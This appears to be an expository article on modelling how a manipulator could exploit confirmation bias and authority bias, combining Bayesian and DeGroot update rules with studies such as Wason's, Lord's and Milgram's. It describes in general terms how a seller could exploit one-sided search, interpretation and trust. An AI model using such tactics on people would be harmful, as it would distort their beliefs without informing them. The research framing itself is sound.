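# Modelling how a manipulator could exploit confirmation bias and authority bias

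## The modelling problem and the concepts it needs

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in favour of what one already believes. Authority bias is the tendency to let a source's standing give it more weight than its reliability on the question warrants. Psychologists study both as features of human judgement. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have built models in which people are agents who follow explicit rules for changing their minds, and have worked out what happens when such agents talk to one another. Combining the two lines of work raises the practical question of what a manipulator who knows about these biases can do to people over many exchanges, and how to calculate it.

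Suppose a man half believes that a herbal supplement helps him sleep, and he follows a doctor online who sells it. She can send him a testimonial when he is inclined to believe and remind him of her qualifications when he wavers. One message probably has little effect. The effect of two hundred might be two hundred times as large, or it might level off after ten, or the messages might leave him unable to learn anything from his own bad nights. We can't tell which by intuition. The answer depends on the rule by which he changes his mind, and rules that look equally reasonable over one exchange can predict very different outcomes over two hundred.

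There is some evidence that sustained one-sided messages influence people. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, describe a study by DellaVigna and Kaplan, who compared American towns that received the Fox News cable channel before the 2000 election with similar towns that received it only afterwards. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had the channel. The result does not show how the channel had this effect. As Acemoglu and Ozdaglar point out, a channel can shift opinion by spreading misinformation or, more benignly, by supplying information that others leave out. Distinguishing the two requires an account of how a listener should respond to a message.

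### Weighing evidence: Bayes' rule

Modellers represent a belief as the probability, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a claim. A signal is one piece of evidence that points to one of two hypotheses, that the supplement works or that it does not. The signal's accuracy, θ, is the probability that it points to the true hypothesis. A signal with θ = 0.5 gives no information about which hypothesis is true.

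Bayes' rule gives the belief that an agent should hold once a signal has arrived. With H for the claim and s for the signal,

P(H | s) = P(s | H) × P(H) / P(s).

Here P(H) is the prior, the belief before the signal, and P(s | H) is the probability of getting that signal if the claim is true. Dividing this equation by the matching one for "not H" removes P(s) and leaves a handier form:

new odds = old odds × P(s | H) / P(s | not H).

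Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a belief p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. A supporting signal of accuracy θ adds log(θ/(1 − θ)), and a contrary signal of the same accuracy subtracts the same amount.

In a constructed example, the man starts with a belief of 0.5, so his log-odds are 0. Three friends have tried the supplement independently, and each friend's verdict is right three times in four, whether or not the supplement works. Each favourable verdict therefore raises his log-odds by log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10, and each unfavourable one lowers them by the same amount. The first friend is in favour, which raises his log-odds to 1.10 and his belief to 0.75. The second is also in favour, which raises them to 2.20 and 0.90. The third found that the supplement did nothing, which returns them to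 1.10 and 0.75. He would have finished at the same belief if the bad report had come first. If the early good reports changed how he interpreted the bad one, so that the order affected his final belief, he would have departed from the rule.

The same arithmetic shows why evidence leads him to the truth in the long run. If the supplement works, each new verdict moves him toward the truth with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25, so his log-odds rise by an average of 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.55. After twenty verdicts they average about 11, which corresponds to a belief above 0.9999. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give the general result, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. Agents who know how accurate their signals are, and whose signals are more accurate than a coin toss, learn the truth with probability one, and any two who see the same signals end up agreeing, however different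 their initial beliefs. The exception is an agent who starts at exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite and so never change. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also warn that convergence may take longer than a lifetime.

That result requires the agent to know P(s | H), which, when the signal comes from another person, depends on how that person chooses what to say. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar illustrate this with an observer who tries to judge whether a line of business is profitable from how well somebody else has done in it. Success depends on effort as well as on the business, so the observer has to know how hard the other person worked. The problem is worse with the doctor who sells supplements. If she sends praise whether or not the product works, each message is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and even her hundredth message should not change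 the man's belief. If he instead mistakes each message for an independent verdict with accuracy 0.75, applying the rule correctly will raise his probability that the product works from 0.5 to 0.996 after five messages.

### Tracking influence: DeGroot's rule

DeGroot (1974) described how a group might reach agreement by pooling its members' opinions. In each round, without any new evidence, every agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions that reach it, including its own. The weights add up to 1, and the weight one agent gives another is called a trust weight, *a*. In models of this family, a belief is a degree of agreement and not strictly a probability. For example, *A Multi-Agent Model for Opinion Evolution under Cognitive Biases* (Alvim, Gaspar da Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses 0 for complete disagreement with a statement and 1 for complete agreement.

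Consider two constructed agents. Ana starts at 0.2 and gives Ben a trust weight of 0.3, keeping 0.7 for herself. Ben starts at 0.8 and gives Ana only 0.1. In the first round

Ana: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38
Ben: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and in the second

Ana: 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.488
Ben: 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.704.

The gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.36 to 0.216, and it keeps shrinking by the same factor as both approach 0.65, three quarters of the way from Ana's starting point to Ben's. They end up closer to Ben's starting point because he gives her opinion a third of the weight she gives his, not because he has offered better reasons. If he gave hers no weight, she would end at his 0.8, which someone trying to sell her something could exploit.

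Agreement of this sort is easy to get. *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (Bradley, 2007) gives the condition, which is roughly that at least one member gives some weight to their own opinion and a chain of positive weights leads to that member from everybody else. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who developed the same model separately, claimed that repeated averaging is the only rational way to combine conflicting judgements. Bradley accepts their premise that the opinion of somebody who knows more is evidence one has to take into account, but concludes that the model is an unsatisfactory account of rational belief revision.

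Bayes' rule and DeGroot's averaging rule can give different results from the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 0.5, and each privately receives one supporting signal of accuracy 0.75, which moves them both to 0.75. If they share their evidence and apply Bayes' rule, the two signals add up to log-odds of 2.20 and both should move to 0.90. If they average their opinions instead, they stay at 0.75. Bayes' rule is for weighing evidence about a fact, whereas DeGroot's tracks how people influence each other and forecasts where their opinions will settle, which may be far from the truth.

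Repetition also has different effects under the two rules. Under Bayes' rule with a mistaken assumption about the source, every further message adds another 1.10, and belief climbs towards certainty. Under DeGroot's rule, a source that keeps stating 0.8 can pull a listener to 0.8 but no further. The choice of rule therefore partly determines the modelled effect of two hundred messages.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) think non-Bayesian models are a more natural way to treat belief manipulation, because the spread of misinformation is very hard to represent in strictly Bayesian ones. They still use Bayes' rule as the reference point, since there are many possible rules of thumb, these lead to different behaviour, and there is too little data to choose among them. The same caution still applies to any model of this kind whose rule nobody has checked against how people behave.

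DeGroot's rule can be rewritten in a form that is easier to modify. Ana's first step becomes 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), which is her old opinion plus her trust weight times her disagreement with Ben. Alvim and colleagues build on this version. In the plain rule, every agent responds in proportion to the disagreement, but real people may ignore a distant opinion or move sharply towards one they admire. Replacing the disagreement in the formula with a function of it lets each agent react in its own way.

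### What makes a departure a bias

Nobody follows either rule exactly, and most departures are noise. Suppose the man misreads one verdict in ten, favourable and unfavourable alike. If the verdicts are right 75 per cent of the time, his readings of them are right 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). He still arrives at the truth, a little later. If he misreads only the unfavourable ones, all his errors are in the favourable direction, and more verdicts bring more errors. A cognitive bias, a notion that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1972, is a systematic departure of this kind, so somebody else can predict it and base a plan on it.

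A bias is a systematic departure from a standard of reasoning, which here is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantially revised in March 2026) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both phrases state the same fact. An agent who uses Bayes' rule and infers nothing from the surgeon's choice of words would respond to them identically, so the difference in patients' choices measures the bias. Without that standard, we would have no reason to call either group of patients mistaken.

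The choice of standard changes what "bias" implies. If an agent has correct assumptions about its sources, falling short of Bayes' rule means wasting evidence. An agent who departs from DeGroot's rule only fails to average opinions, and may be better off for it. Someone who discounts opinions far from their own is biased by that standard even when those opinions are false. Psychologists also disagree about what counts as a bias. Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the conditions they actually face. A modeller need not take sides, but has to say which standard is in use and what the agent knew.

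### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Now suppose the surgeon knows about the framing effect and quotes the survival rate to get consent. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons. They disagree about what manipulation is and whether the surgeon is manipulating the patient.

One family of theories identifies manipulation with hidden influence. That fits the framing effect well enough, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Another view is that manipulation is trickery that induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and argues that it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not trick anybody, which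 has led some writers to treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Robert Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by saying that the manipulator induces a mistake, either in what the target thinks or in acting against better judgement. Michael Klenk sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons to the target. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that manipulation has any clear boundary. Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition is possible, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for writing law.

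An approximate definition is also good enough for writing equations. In the models discussed here, a manipulator is an agent that chooses its messages for their effect on others' beliefs or trust, without regard to whether they inform. This is closest to Klenk's view. The definition covers a doctor who truthfully reports the three trials that favoured her product and omits the seven that did not. It also covers one of the everyday tactics on the encyclopedia's list, making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. In a model, that message raises a trust weight and may leave the belief itself unchanged at first. The definition excludes nagging and emotional blackmail when they work by making refusal unpleasant, without changing anyone's mind. This is a real loss of coverage, but a tolerable one when the subject is belief.

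An honest persuader and a manipulator differ in what they would have said had the facts been different. The persuader's message would have changed, which is why a listener can learn from it, whereas the manipulator's would have changed only if that served the manipulator's purpose. This test is imperfect because a sincere zealot would also have said the same thing regardless of the facts, so a listener can learn as little from the zealot as from the manipulator. Unlike the zealot, the manipulator fits the message to the person who receives it.

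The modeller then works in a fixed order, first deciding what behaviour counts as each bias, then writing each bias as an update rule, connecting the agents in a network, and giving the manipulator a goal and a set of possible messages. The modeller next defines a measure of independent thinking, which is how far an agent's belief still responds to its own evidence when the manipulator's messages are held fixed. The modeller then runs the same manipulator against an unbiased listener to see how much of the damage the biases account for, and finally fits the model's parameters to data from real people.

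## Deciding what counts as confirmation bias

Psychologists have used the term confirmation bias for four different things. A man who believes in his herbal supplement might look up only the favourable reviews. He might read all the reviews but look for flaws only in the unfavourable ones. He might read them all fairly but, a month later, remember mostly the favourable ones. Or he might learn that the trial that convinced him never took place, and still believe in the supplement. Some psychologists use the term only for the first. Frimer (2017) separates selective exposure, interpretation and memory, and describes them as working together.

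Biased search, interpretation and memory may well work together in life, but one formula can't cover them because each acts at a different point. Search determines which signals reach the agent, and interpretation determines what a signal counts for once it arrives. Memory alters the stock of old signals, and an agent who keeps a belief after its grounds have gone has failed to subtract a discredited signal from the total. The difference also affects what a manipulator has to do. The doctor who sells the supplement only has to be easy to find to exploit one-sided search, but she needs evidence vague enough for the agent to read either way if she is to exploit one-sided interpretation.

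### One-sided search

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Wason chose it because many narrower rules also fit 2, 4, 6, and any triple that fits one of those also fits the true rule. Someone who suspects "goes up in twos" and tries only triples that go up in twos will therefore always be told that their triples conform.

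Six students got the rule right at the first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced anything. The successful students tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triple that conflicted with a reason they had given. One 19-year-old student who got it wrong tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, and announced that the rule was a progression of adding two. The triples tried by one successful student included 6-4-2 and 8-54-98.

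Wason considered whether students used to number puzzles had assumed that only one rule could fit. That assumption may explain some of the first errors. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten announced the correct rule at the next attempt, so they evidently could test a guess once they knew the obvious one was wrong. But the assumption does not explain why nine other students announced two or more wrong rules.

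A more serious objection came from Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who argued in 1987 that it is often sensible to test cases that should fit one's hypothesis, which they called the positive test strategy. Batista and Griffiths, who ran a version of the 2-4-6 task with a chatbot supplying the triples, write in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that Klayman and Ha showed the strategy is close to the best way of gathering information when the thing one is looking for is rare. In a constructed example, a wood holds 1,000 mushrooms, of which 20 are poisonous, and a forager suspects that the poisonous ones are the 20 with red caps. In fact, only ten of the red ones are poisonous. If she sends one red mushroom to a laboratory, she has an even chance of finding out that her rule is wrong. If she instead sends one of the other 980, hoping to find a poisonous mushroom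 that her rule misses, her chance is about one in a hundred.

Wason's task reverses the forager's situation, since the students' guesses were narrower than the truth and no triple that fitted such a guess could ever get a no. Under Bayes' rule, a yes to 8-10-12 is certain if the rule is "add two" and equally certain if the rule is "any increasing numbers". The likelihood ratio between those two rules is 1, as it was for praise from a doctor who praises her product whatever its merits, and the answer should leave the odds between them alone. (It does count against some other guesses, such as multiples of the first number.)

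Asking a question that is bound to get a yes becomes a bias only when the asker treats the yes as support. The economists Rabin and Schrag reviewed the psychology before building a model on it in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). They accept that much of what was called confirmation bias could be rational testing, but still think the evidence suggests that people do not fully appreciate how little such questions teach them. The same thing seems to happen with search engines. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often type queries such as "caffeine health risks" rather than the neutral "caffeine health effects", and do not spontaneously correct for the slant in the results.

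Unlike Wason's students, participants in another large body of experiments know what answer they will get, because they choose between items whose titles or summaries reveal which side they take. In *Feeling validated versus being correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) statistically combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. They found a moderate preference for congenial information, meaning information that supports what the chooser already thinks or does. The average effect was d = 0.36, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Frimer cites a figure of 0.46 for political issues from the same meta-analysis. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

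Even a two-to-one preference can have a large effect on somebody who forgets that he has it. Suppose, in another constructed example, that equal numbers of reviews favour and oppose the supplement, but the man reads twenty favourable ones and ten unfavourable. If he starts at a probability of 0.5 and treats each review as an independent verdict with accuracy 0.75, the surplus of ten favourable reviews adds 11 to his log-odds and takes him above 0.9999. If he had allowed for the way he picked his reading, he would have seen that the surplus reflected only his own choices.

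The preference also varies with circumstances, so a modeller should be wary of treating 0.36 as a constant. Hart and colleagues found that it depends on how strongly people want to defend their position and how strongly they want to be accurate. Albarracín's example of the accuracy motive is a buyer who loves a house and has it inspected anyway. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people look for health information, participants who faced a suggested threat to their health chose reassuring material. The researchers tentatively suggest that the wish for reassurance can override the wish to defend one's opinion. That would matter to a seller of remedies, because a worried sceptic might still click on good news. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, report that the preference can reverse. Many people, given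 the choice, read neither side. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, cite research in which large numbers of viewers avoided political news by switching to entertainment.

### One-sided interpretation

People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this at Stanford in 1979, and Guess and Coppock, who repeated it, describe the procedure in detail. From a survey of 151 undergraduates, Lord and colleagues picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one of which found that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their view. The student then read the study's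 methods and criticisms of it, judged how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay, and rated the change of view again.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the conduct of the study favouring deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the study against it, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading the same two studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

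The intermediate ratings are at least as useful to a modeller. After reading cards that gave only the results, both groups reported moving with the evidence. Opponents, for example, moved 0.4 points towards the death penalty after the favourable result and 0.9 points away after the unfavourable one. Supporters reported moving in favour after either study, and opponents against, only once they had seen the methods and criticisms. The bias seems to have arisen while the students were looking for flaws. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found the same process in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder at refuting them, and judged them weaker.

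Lord's conclusion that mixed evidence polarises people has held up less well than his finding about the ratings. He and his colleagues asked the students how their own views had changed, and someone can sincerely say that an hour's reading has strengthened a view that has not moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarisation in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock, however, no replication that measured change by comparing attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe genuine polarisation, a shift from a moderate position to an extreme one, as "real but infrequent". They distinguish it from a shift from neutral to moderate when someone is made to think about the issue. These findings are compatible if a few people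 move apart while the averages stay the same.

In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous found a clearer split on a different subject. According to Rabin and Schrag, he gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology identical material about the accident at Three Mile Island and a false military alert that could have led to a missile launch. Among supporters, 54 per cent became more favourable and 7 per cent less favourable, while among opponents, 45 per cent became more hostile and 7 per cent less hostile. The other 39 per cent of supporters and 48 per cent of opponents did not change their views. A formula that makes every agent's view slightly more extreme each time would therefore match the direction of the average change in each group but be wrong about roughly half the individuals.

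Guess and Coppock think the main fault in Lord's experiment is that it had no control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so nobody could tell what they would have thought after reading something else. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people recruited online and found the same pattern. Supporters rated the study favouring deterrence 3.24 points higher than the opposing study for how well it was conducted, opponents rated it 2.81 points lower, and each group said its original views had strengthened. They also randomly assigned other participants to read two reports in favour of deterrence, two against, or combinations that included an inconclusive one. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Reading two favourable reports rather than two unfavourable ones raised belief in the deterrent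 effect by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. The shifts in support for the penalty were smaller, at 0.68 points for supporters and 0.23 for opponents, and the estimates behind the opponents' figure are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

People rated the uncongenial study lower but still moved towards its conclusion. If anything, uncongenial reports moved beliefs more than congenial ones. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by about 0.36 points, whereas a report in favour raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, a favourable report raised belief by 0.31 and an unfavourable one lowered it by 0.20. Part of this difference may arise because supporters started near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, so both had less room to become more extreme. But a modeller who used Lord's quality ratings directly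 as weights in an update rule would have predicted that congenial reports moved beliefs more.

Two more experiments by Guess and Coppock had similar results. One presented evidence about gun control to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and the other used videos about the minimum wage. Of the 24 average effects they estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. They followed people up only in the experiments on the minimum wage and capital punishment, where the effects were somewhat smaller but still present at least ten days later.

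Rabin and Schrag credit the economist Jeff Ely with pointing out a further problem with Lord's design. Some people may be disposed from the start to read ambiguous evidence about punishment one way, and others the opposite way. That disposition would explain both the side they were on when they arrived and how they read the two studies, without their current belief having any effect. Planting a belief would let a manipulator distort how someone reads later evidence only if current belief, rather than disposition, shapes the reading.

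To rule out Ely's explanation, an experimenter has to create the belief, as John Darley and Paget Gross did in 1983 with 70 undergraduates and videos of a nine-year-old girl. Rabin and Schrag report that one group read that her parents were graduates in white-collar jobs and watched her play in a prosperous suburb, while the other read that her parents had blue-collar jobs and no degrees and watched her play in a poor part of a city. Half of each group then estimated her reading level in school grades, averaging 4.29 for the suburban version and 3.90 for the inner-city one. The other half first watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Their estimates averaged 4.67 and 3.71, a gap of 0.96 of a grade compared with 0.39 for those who hadn't seen the second video.

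The students who saw the suburban girl had no prior disposition that the others lacked, so the planted expectation must have shaped how they read her answers. Bayes' rule does not allow this if both groups agree on how likely an able or a weak child is to give each answer, because the same answers would then multiply both groups' odds by the same factor and move them in the same direction. Some theorists argue that people who disagree about those likelihoods can polarise rationally. Each average came from fewer than 20 people, but Rabin and Schrag say they chose the reading estimates because reading gave the least support to confirmation bias of any school subject tested.

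Interpreting unclear evidence in the light of what one already believes can be reasonable. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads a muddled exam answer generously because the pupil has done well before. She makes a mistake if she then treats the generous mark as new evidence of ability, because her prior belief has already influenced the mark. With numbers invented for illustration, she starts with a probability of 0.75 that the pupil is able, and the muddled answer is as likely from an able pupil as from a weak one. She should stay at 0.75, but if she counts the answer as a supporting signal of accuracy 0.75, she goes to 0.90.

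Lord and colleagues made the same distinction when they discussed their own results. A modeller can use it to define the bias as counting the belief twice. The distinction also implies that the bias should be weak where evidence leaves little to interpret. Rabin and Schrag expect less bias when a teacher marks multiple-choice answers, and they cite Gideon Keren's finding of no confirmation bias in simple visual judgements.

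Personal experience is seldom like a multiple-choice test. The man with the supplement has to compare his good and bad nights with the evenings he took it, and people are poor at spotting such connections between events separated in time. Jennings, Amabile and Ross, whom Rabin and Schrag cite, found that people underestimate a correlation when they have no theory about it, and exaggerate or imagine one when they do. So a seller who supplies the theory may distort how the man interprets his nights without giving him any false evidence about them.

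### One-sided memory

The evidence for one-sided memory is weaker than the evidence for one-sided search or interpretation, though some experiments do find it. Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor had people read a profile of a woman who behaved in both introverted and extroverted ways, and later asked what they remembered. People judging her for a librarian's job recalled more of the introverted behaviour, and people judging her for a job selling property recalled more of the extroverted behaviour. In another experiment, believers in extrasensory perception who had read evidence against it remembered less than the other participants, and some recalled the evidence as favourable.

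The meta-analysis *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* found that studies had only inconsistently shown better memory for information that supports a person's attitudes. It suggests that people can defend an attitude without avoiding what threatens it. They often attend to uncongenial information, examine it carefully, store it accurately and remember it fairly well. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people scrutinise contrary arguments harder, since working to refute an argument helps a person remember it. A model in which agents both scrutinise contrary evidence harder and forget it faster may therefore combine two effects that tend to work against each other. The safer default is equal forgetting on both sides, with one-sided forgetting tested later as a variation.

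### Beliefs that outlive their grounds

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. To test for it cleanly, an experimenter would give people evidence for a belief, withdraw that evidence, and see whether the belief returned to its original strength. Wason did a small, informal version of this with his students. After he told them that a rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently thinking it was new. Wason compared this to magic, where a spell's failure can always be blamed on bad pronunciation.

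People can hold on to a first guess without misreading later evidence. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures and slowly brought them into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a severe blur eventually recognised the pictures, compared with more than half of those who began with a light blur, although both groups finished with the same image. Those who began with a severe blur may have settled on a bad guess and then stopped attending to the clearer images. Rabin and Schrag point out that this could be reasonable if attention takes effort. Such a person ignores evidence both for and against the guess, whereas someone with confirmation bias misreads evidence against it as support.

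In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction can strengthen the belief it contradicts. They embedded corrections in mock news articles, and conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. If people generally reacted this way, a manipulator could use her opponents' fact-checks to spread her own claims.

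Corrections mostly do not backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 polarised issues, chosen because one would expect the effect there, and found no correction that triggered it. An earlier version of their work, cited by Guess and Coppock, found one backfire in 36 tests and failed to reproduce the original result. However, Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a misperception about vaccines lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to it, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same a year later. Guess and Coppock add that average results cannot rule out a minority who react perversely, and that people might behave differently in a bitter argument than when reading a summary on a screen.

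Backfire is therefore a poor default for a model, though it is reasonable to allow it in a small share of agents. Its rarity does not rule out belief perseverance. Wood and Porter show that people heed corrections, but their beliefs may still drop only part of the way back. A man whose belief rose from 0.5 to 0.9 because of an invented trial, then dropped to 0.7 when he learned it was invented, has heeded the correction but still believes the claim more than he has grounds to.

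### What each process demands of a formula

Search takes up two rows in the table because testing a guess and choosing what to read are different acts.

| Process | Best evidence | What a formula for it must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided search: testing a guess | Wason: 15 of the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule had tried nothing that conflicted with their reasons | The agent asks questions that its guess says will get a yes, and counts the yes as support even when every rival guess predicted it too |
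| One-sided search: choosing what to read | Hart and colleagues: d = 0.36 in favour of congenial information | A preference of roughly two to one, which weakens when accuracy matters; some contrary evidence always gets through |
| One-sided interpretation | Darley and Gross: the same video widened a planted gap from 0.39 to 0.96 of a grade | Current belief changes how the agent reads ambiguous evidence, and clear evidence much less; on average, contrary evidence still moves belief the right way, as Guess and Coppock found |
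| One-sided memory | *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*: inconsistent effects across studies | Equal forgetting by default, with faster loss of contrary evidence as an optional extra |
| Keeping a belief after its grounds have gone | Wason: rejected rules restated in new words; Wood and Porter: no backfire on 52 issues | A correction lowers belief, perhaps not all the way back; it raises belief only in rare cases |

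## Deciding what counts as authority bias

Suppose the doctor tells the man to double his dose of the supplement, and he does. He may now think that two capsules work better than one, or he may just find it awkward to say no to a doctor. People call both authority bias, but only the first is a change of belief. An update rule that treats every act of obedience as a change of belief will overstate how much authority changes opinions. The most famous experiments on authority are about obedience, so a modeller has to work out how much can be learned about belief from them.

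### Doing what an authority orders

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. The experimenter told each man to test a "learner" in the next room on word pairs and to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time on a panel that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then went silent. Whenever a man balked, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter could not enforce these orders, and had told the men that they could keep their $4.50 pay whatever happened.

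Twenty-six of the 40 participants went up to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Fourteen psychology students at Yale had predicted that at most three in a hundred would reach 450.

Many of the men who obeyed the experimenter clearly did not agree with him. Some called the procedure stupid and senseless while continuing it. An observer described a businessman who pushed his fist into his forehead, muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", and obeyed to the end. He seems to have believed throughout that the shocks should stop, so a model would represent the experimenter as changing his action but not his belief.

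But the experimenter also made a factual claim. He told anyone who asked that the shocks might be painful but caused no permanent tissue damage, and Milgram lists this assurance among the likely reasons for obedience. A man who believed this had updated a belief on the experimenter's authority and then acted on that belief. The figure of 26 out of 40 counts such men together with the businessman.

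The same ambiguity affects a hospital study that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published in 1966. He found that 21 of 22 nurses would have given a patient a dangerous dose of a drug on a doctor's instruction, although official guidance forbade it. A nurse might have been afraid to refuse. She might also have reasoned that a doctor who asked for so much must know something she didn't, and so treated the order as evidence that the dose was safe. The order was some evidence of safety, since doctors order safe doses far more often than dangerous ones.

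Later experimenters have found similar levels of obedience using milder procedures. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, where they first heard the learner protest. He could estimate what they would have done next because 79 per cent of the people who passed that point in the original version had continued to the end. Obedience was only slightly lower than Milgram had found. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used a similar shortened procedure with 80 people in Poland. Of the 40 who only tested the learner, 36 went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first taught him the material. That difference could be chance, but the experimenter had to prompt those who had taught significantly more often. He had the same standing in both groups, so if teaching made people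 more reluctant, it did so without making him less credible.

Grzyb and Dolinski also cite a comparison across Milgram's variants that bears more directly on belief. On average, about 11 per cent of people went to the end when they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55 per cent when stopping meant a direct clash. This is hard to explain if the experimenter had persuaded people that the shocks were justified, because a persuaded person would have carried on even when stopping was easy.

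Some critics doubt that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 variants, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that 56 per cent of the respondents had defied the experimenter at some point. According to Dolan, those who believed the learner was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to do so.

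This is hard to reconcile with Milgram's original report, in which the men rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on average, on a scale that ended at 14. People also filled in the questionnaires afterwards, when a man who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say he had suspected a trick. Other scholars answer that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved across the many replications. But if Perry and colleagues are even partly right, some of the most obedient participants thought the experimenter was lying to them. Obedience would then have been highest among the people who trusted his word least, which is the reverse of what a model of belief would predict.

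Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, give belief a larger role, arguing that people went along because they identified with science and thought the research worthwhile. Participants tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. The share who obeyed ranged from none to nearly all across the variants, and over the whole series most people did not go to 450 volts. Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, gives full obedience as 47.5 per cent in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, compared with 65 per cent in the version with the pounding on the wall.

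There is less direct evidence for this account. Milgram never measured how far people identified with the experimenter or with the learner, so researchers later asked observers to estimate it from descriptions of each variant. *Shock Treatment*, a paper on restaging the experiments with digital technology, reports a strong correlation between those estimates and obedience but warns that estimates made after the fact are not conclusive. In the online studies of *Engaged followership and toxic science*, people's willingness to follow harmful instructions depended partly on what they thought of the cause. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this account, citing an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. They also think people rebelled at the words "no other choice" because these contradicted a promise that participants could leave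 at any time.

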